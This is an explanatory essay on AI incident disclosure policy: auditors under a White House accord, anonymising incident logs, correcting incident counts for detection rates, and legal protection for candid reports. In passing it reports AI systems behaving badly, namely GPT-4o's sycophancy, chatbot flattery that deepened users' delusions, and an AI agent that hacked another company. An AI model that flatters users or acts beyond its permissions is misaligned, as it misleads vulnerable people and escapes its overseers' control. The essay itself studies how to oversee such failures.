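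The state suits could well be settled before a court makes any findings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle nearly every state's claims over teenagers and social media. AsiaOne treats that settlement as a sign that coordinated suits work. A settlement can change a product faster than a verdict, but it can also leave the internal records sealed unless the states insist on publication.

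### Outside auditors under the White House accord

Outside auditors could obtain records without a lawsuit. On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

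The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Whether those auditors will examine behavioural failures depends largely on how the standards define an internal control. An auditor could approve a company that had never measured sycophancy if the term covers only security and dangerous capabilities. If it includes the process for releasing a model, the auditor could ask whether testers objected and who overruled them.

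The accord differs from the attorneys general's demands in two ways. The attorneys general wanted audits that regulators can review, and a promise to hire an auditor does not by itself give a regulator the report. They also wrote to Character.AI, Replika, Chai and Nomi, whose apps are built for long personal conversations, but none of these is among the six companies in the accord.

### Whether disclosure exposes users

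Companies object to public incident logs because a short description can identify someone. People who read the news could recognise "a 56-year-old man in Connecticut", and friends and relatives can recognise much vaguer entries. People who became deluded have good reason to want their episode kept out of a public database.

The usual approach is to publish less and give the details only to regulators. SB 243 forbids personal information in the yearly reports it requires. Under the EU code, companies send their reports to the authorities and redact them where other EU laws require it. A public log could group cases by month and type and leave out any category with fewer than, for example, ten users. This would omit unusual cases, as Clio's summaries do, but regulators could still read those in full.

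Aviation has handled such reports for longer, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential accounts of unsafe events, and staff remove identifying details before adding the accounts to a public database. The system has collected more than two million reports, so confidentiality and publication can coexist. But these reports mostly describe a few minutes of professional work, and a five-month conversation with an AI system about a marriage is much harder to make anonymous without removing the evidence.

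### Whether counts punish the companies that look hardest

Suppose one company has 1,000 harmful conversations and finds 60% of them, while another has 3,000 and finds 10%. The first publishes 600 incidents and the second 300, so the safer company looks twice as bad. Its managers may well conclude that they should search less.

This objection is correct about raw counts. The solution is for each company to publish, along with its count, how many conversations it examined, how it chose them, and what share of known failures its method detects. A company can estimate that share by adding artificial conversations with known failures to the search. A reader can then estimate the true totals by dividing 600 by 0.6 and 300 by 0.1. In practice the detection rates would be uncertain, and the counts would also need correcting for false alarms, but even rough rates would show that the second company's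 search missed most of its failures.

Voluntary reporting can miss most of the events it is meant to count. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with an independent review of patients' records, and found that the reports had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. Staff often had not thought the event was the kind they were supposed to report. Voluntary reports would probably capture an even smaller share of sycophancy, because it is harder to notice than an event such as a patient's fall. Public logs therefore need a definition of sycophancy with examples, and an outside check on a random sample of conversations.

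Imperfect disclosure can still improve behaviour. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared US states before and after they required companies to notify people of data breaches. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. The benefit is modest, and breaches are easier to define than flattery. Someone who learns that a thief has their card number can cancel the card, but it is less obvious what a person should do on learning that a chatbot flattered them months earlier.

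### Whether written records discourage candour

OpenAI's experience gives companies good reason to worry that what they write down will be used against them. In May 2025, it published an unusually detailed account of the GPT-4o failure. The state attorneys general cited that account against 13 companies, arguing that "GenAI developers admit" the risks of sycophancy. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had been "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The October suits also cite OpenAI's statements about an AI agent that hacked another company.

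Data breach investigations provide evidence that fear of lawsuits changes what people write. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and breach investigators. They found that lawyers often take control of an investigation to keep its findings confidential, restrict who can read them, and increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. The company then lacks the document most likely to help it prevent the next breach. An AI company could easily handle a sycophancy investigation the same way.

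Existing law gives some protection. In California, where many of the private suits are, plaintiffs generally can't use a company's later repairs to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. So the rollback of HH would not normally count as an admission of negligence. But the state's supreme court decided in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict liability for defective products, and an analysis of what went wrong may not count as a repair.

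Regulators can agree not to treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. The European Commission's template for general-purpose models takes this approach, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm compares it with the EU's data breach rules, under which a notification doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but is cautious about whether the principle will hold in practice. The principle also wouldn't stop a private plaintiff from using the reported facts.

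US aviation goes further by generally barring the regulator from using a pilot's confidential report to penalise the pilot. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty for it. Crimes and accidents are excluded. The regulator can still investigate the event itself using radar data and recordings.

There is some evidence from medicine that disclosing errors need not increase lawsuits. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) studied the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had begun telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. New claims fell by about a third and lawsuits by about two thirds. The study compared one hospital system with its own past, so claims may have fallen for other reasons. A company that published its failures without compensating anyone could also expect less goodwill.

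A rule for AI companies could follow aviation in separating records of what happened from later analysis. Transcripts, system prompts, test results and approvals would remain available to courts. A company's analysis of its own mistake could get limited protection if the company reported the incident promptly and in full. Companies would then have less reason to avoid investigating, but they could not use a frank report to keep evidence of a bad launch from the courts.

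Testers' objections should stay among the unprotected records, although a tester who expects to be quoted in court may write less. Testers still have a reason to put warnings in writing, because a written warning protects them if the launch goes badly. The approver has a reason to answer a warning properly, because a judge will find "we checked 500 replies and the problem appeared in two" much more persuasive than no answer.
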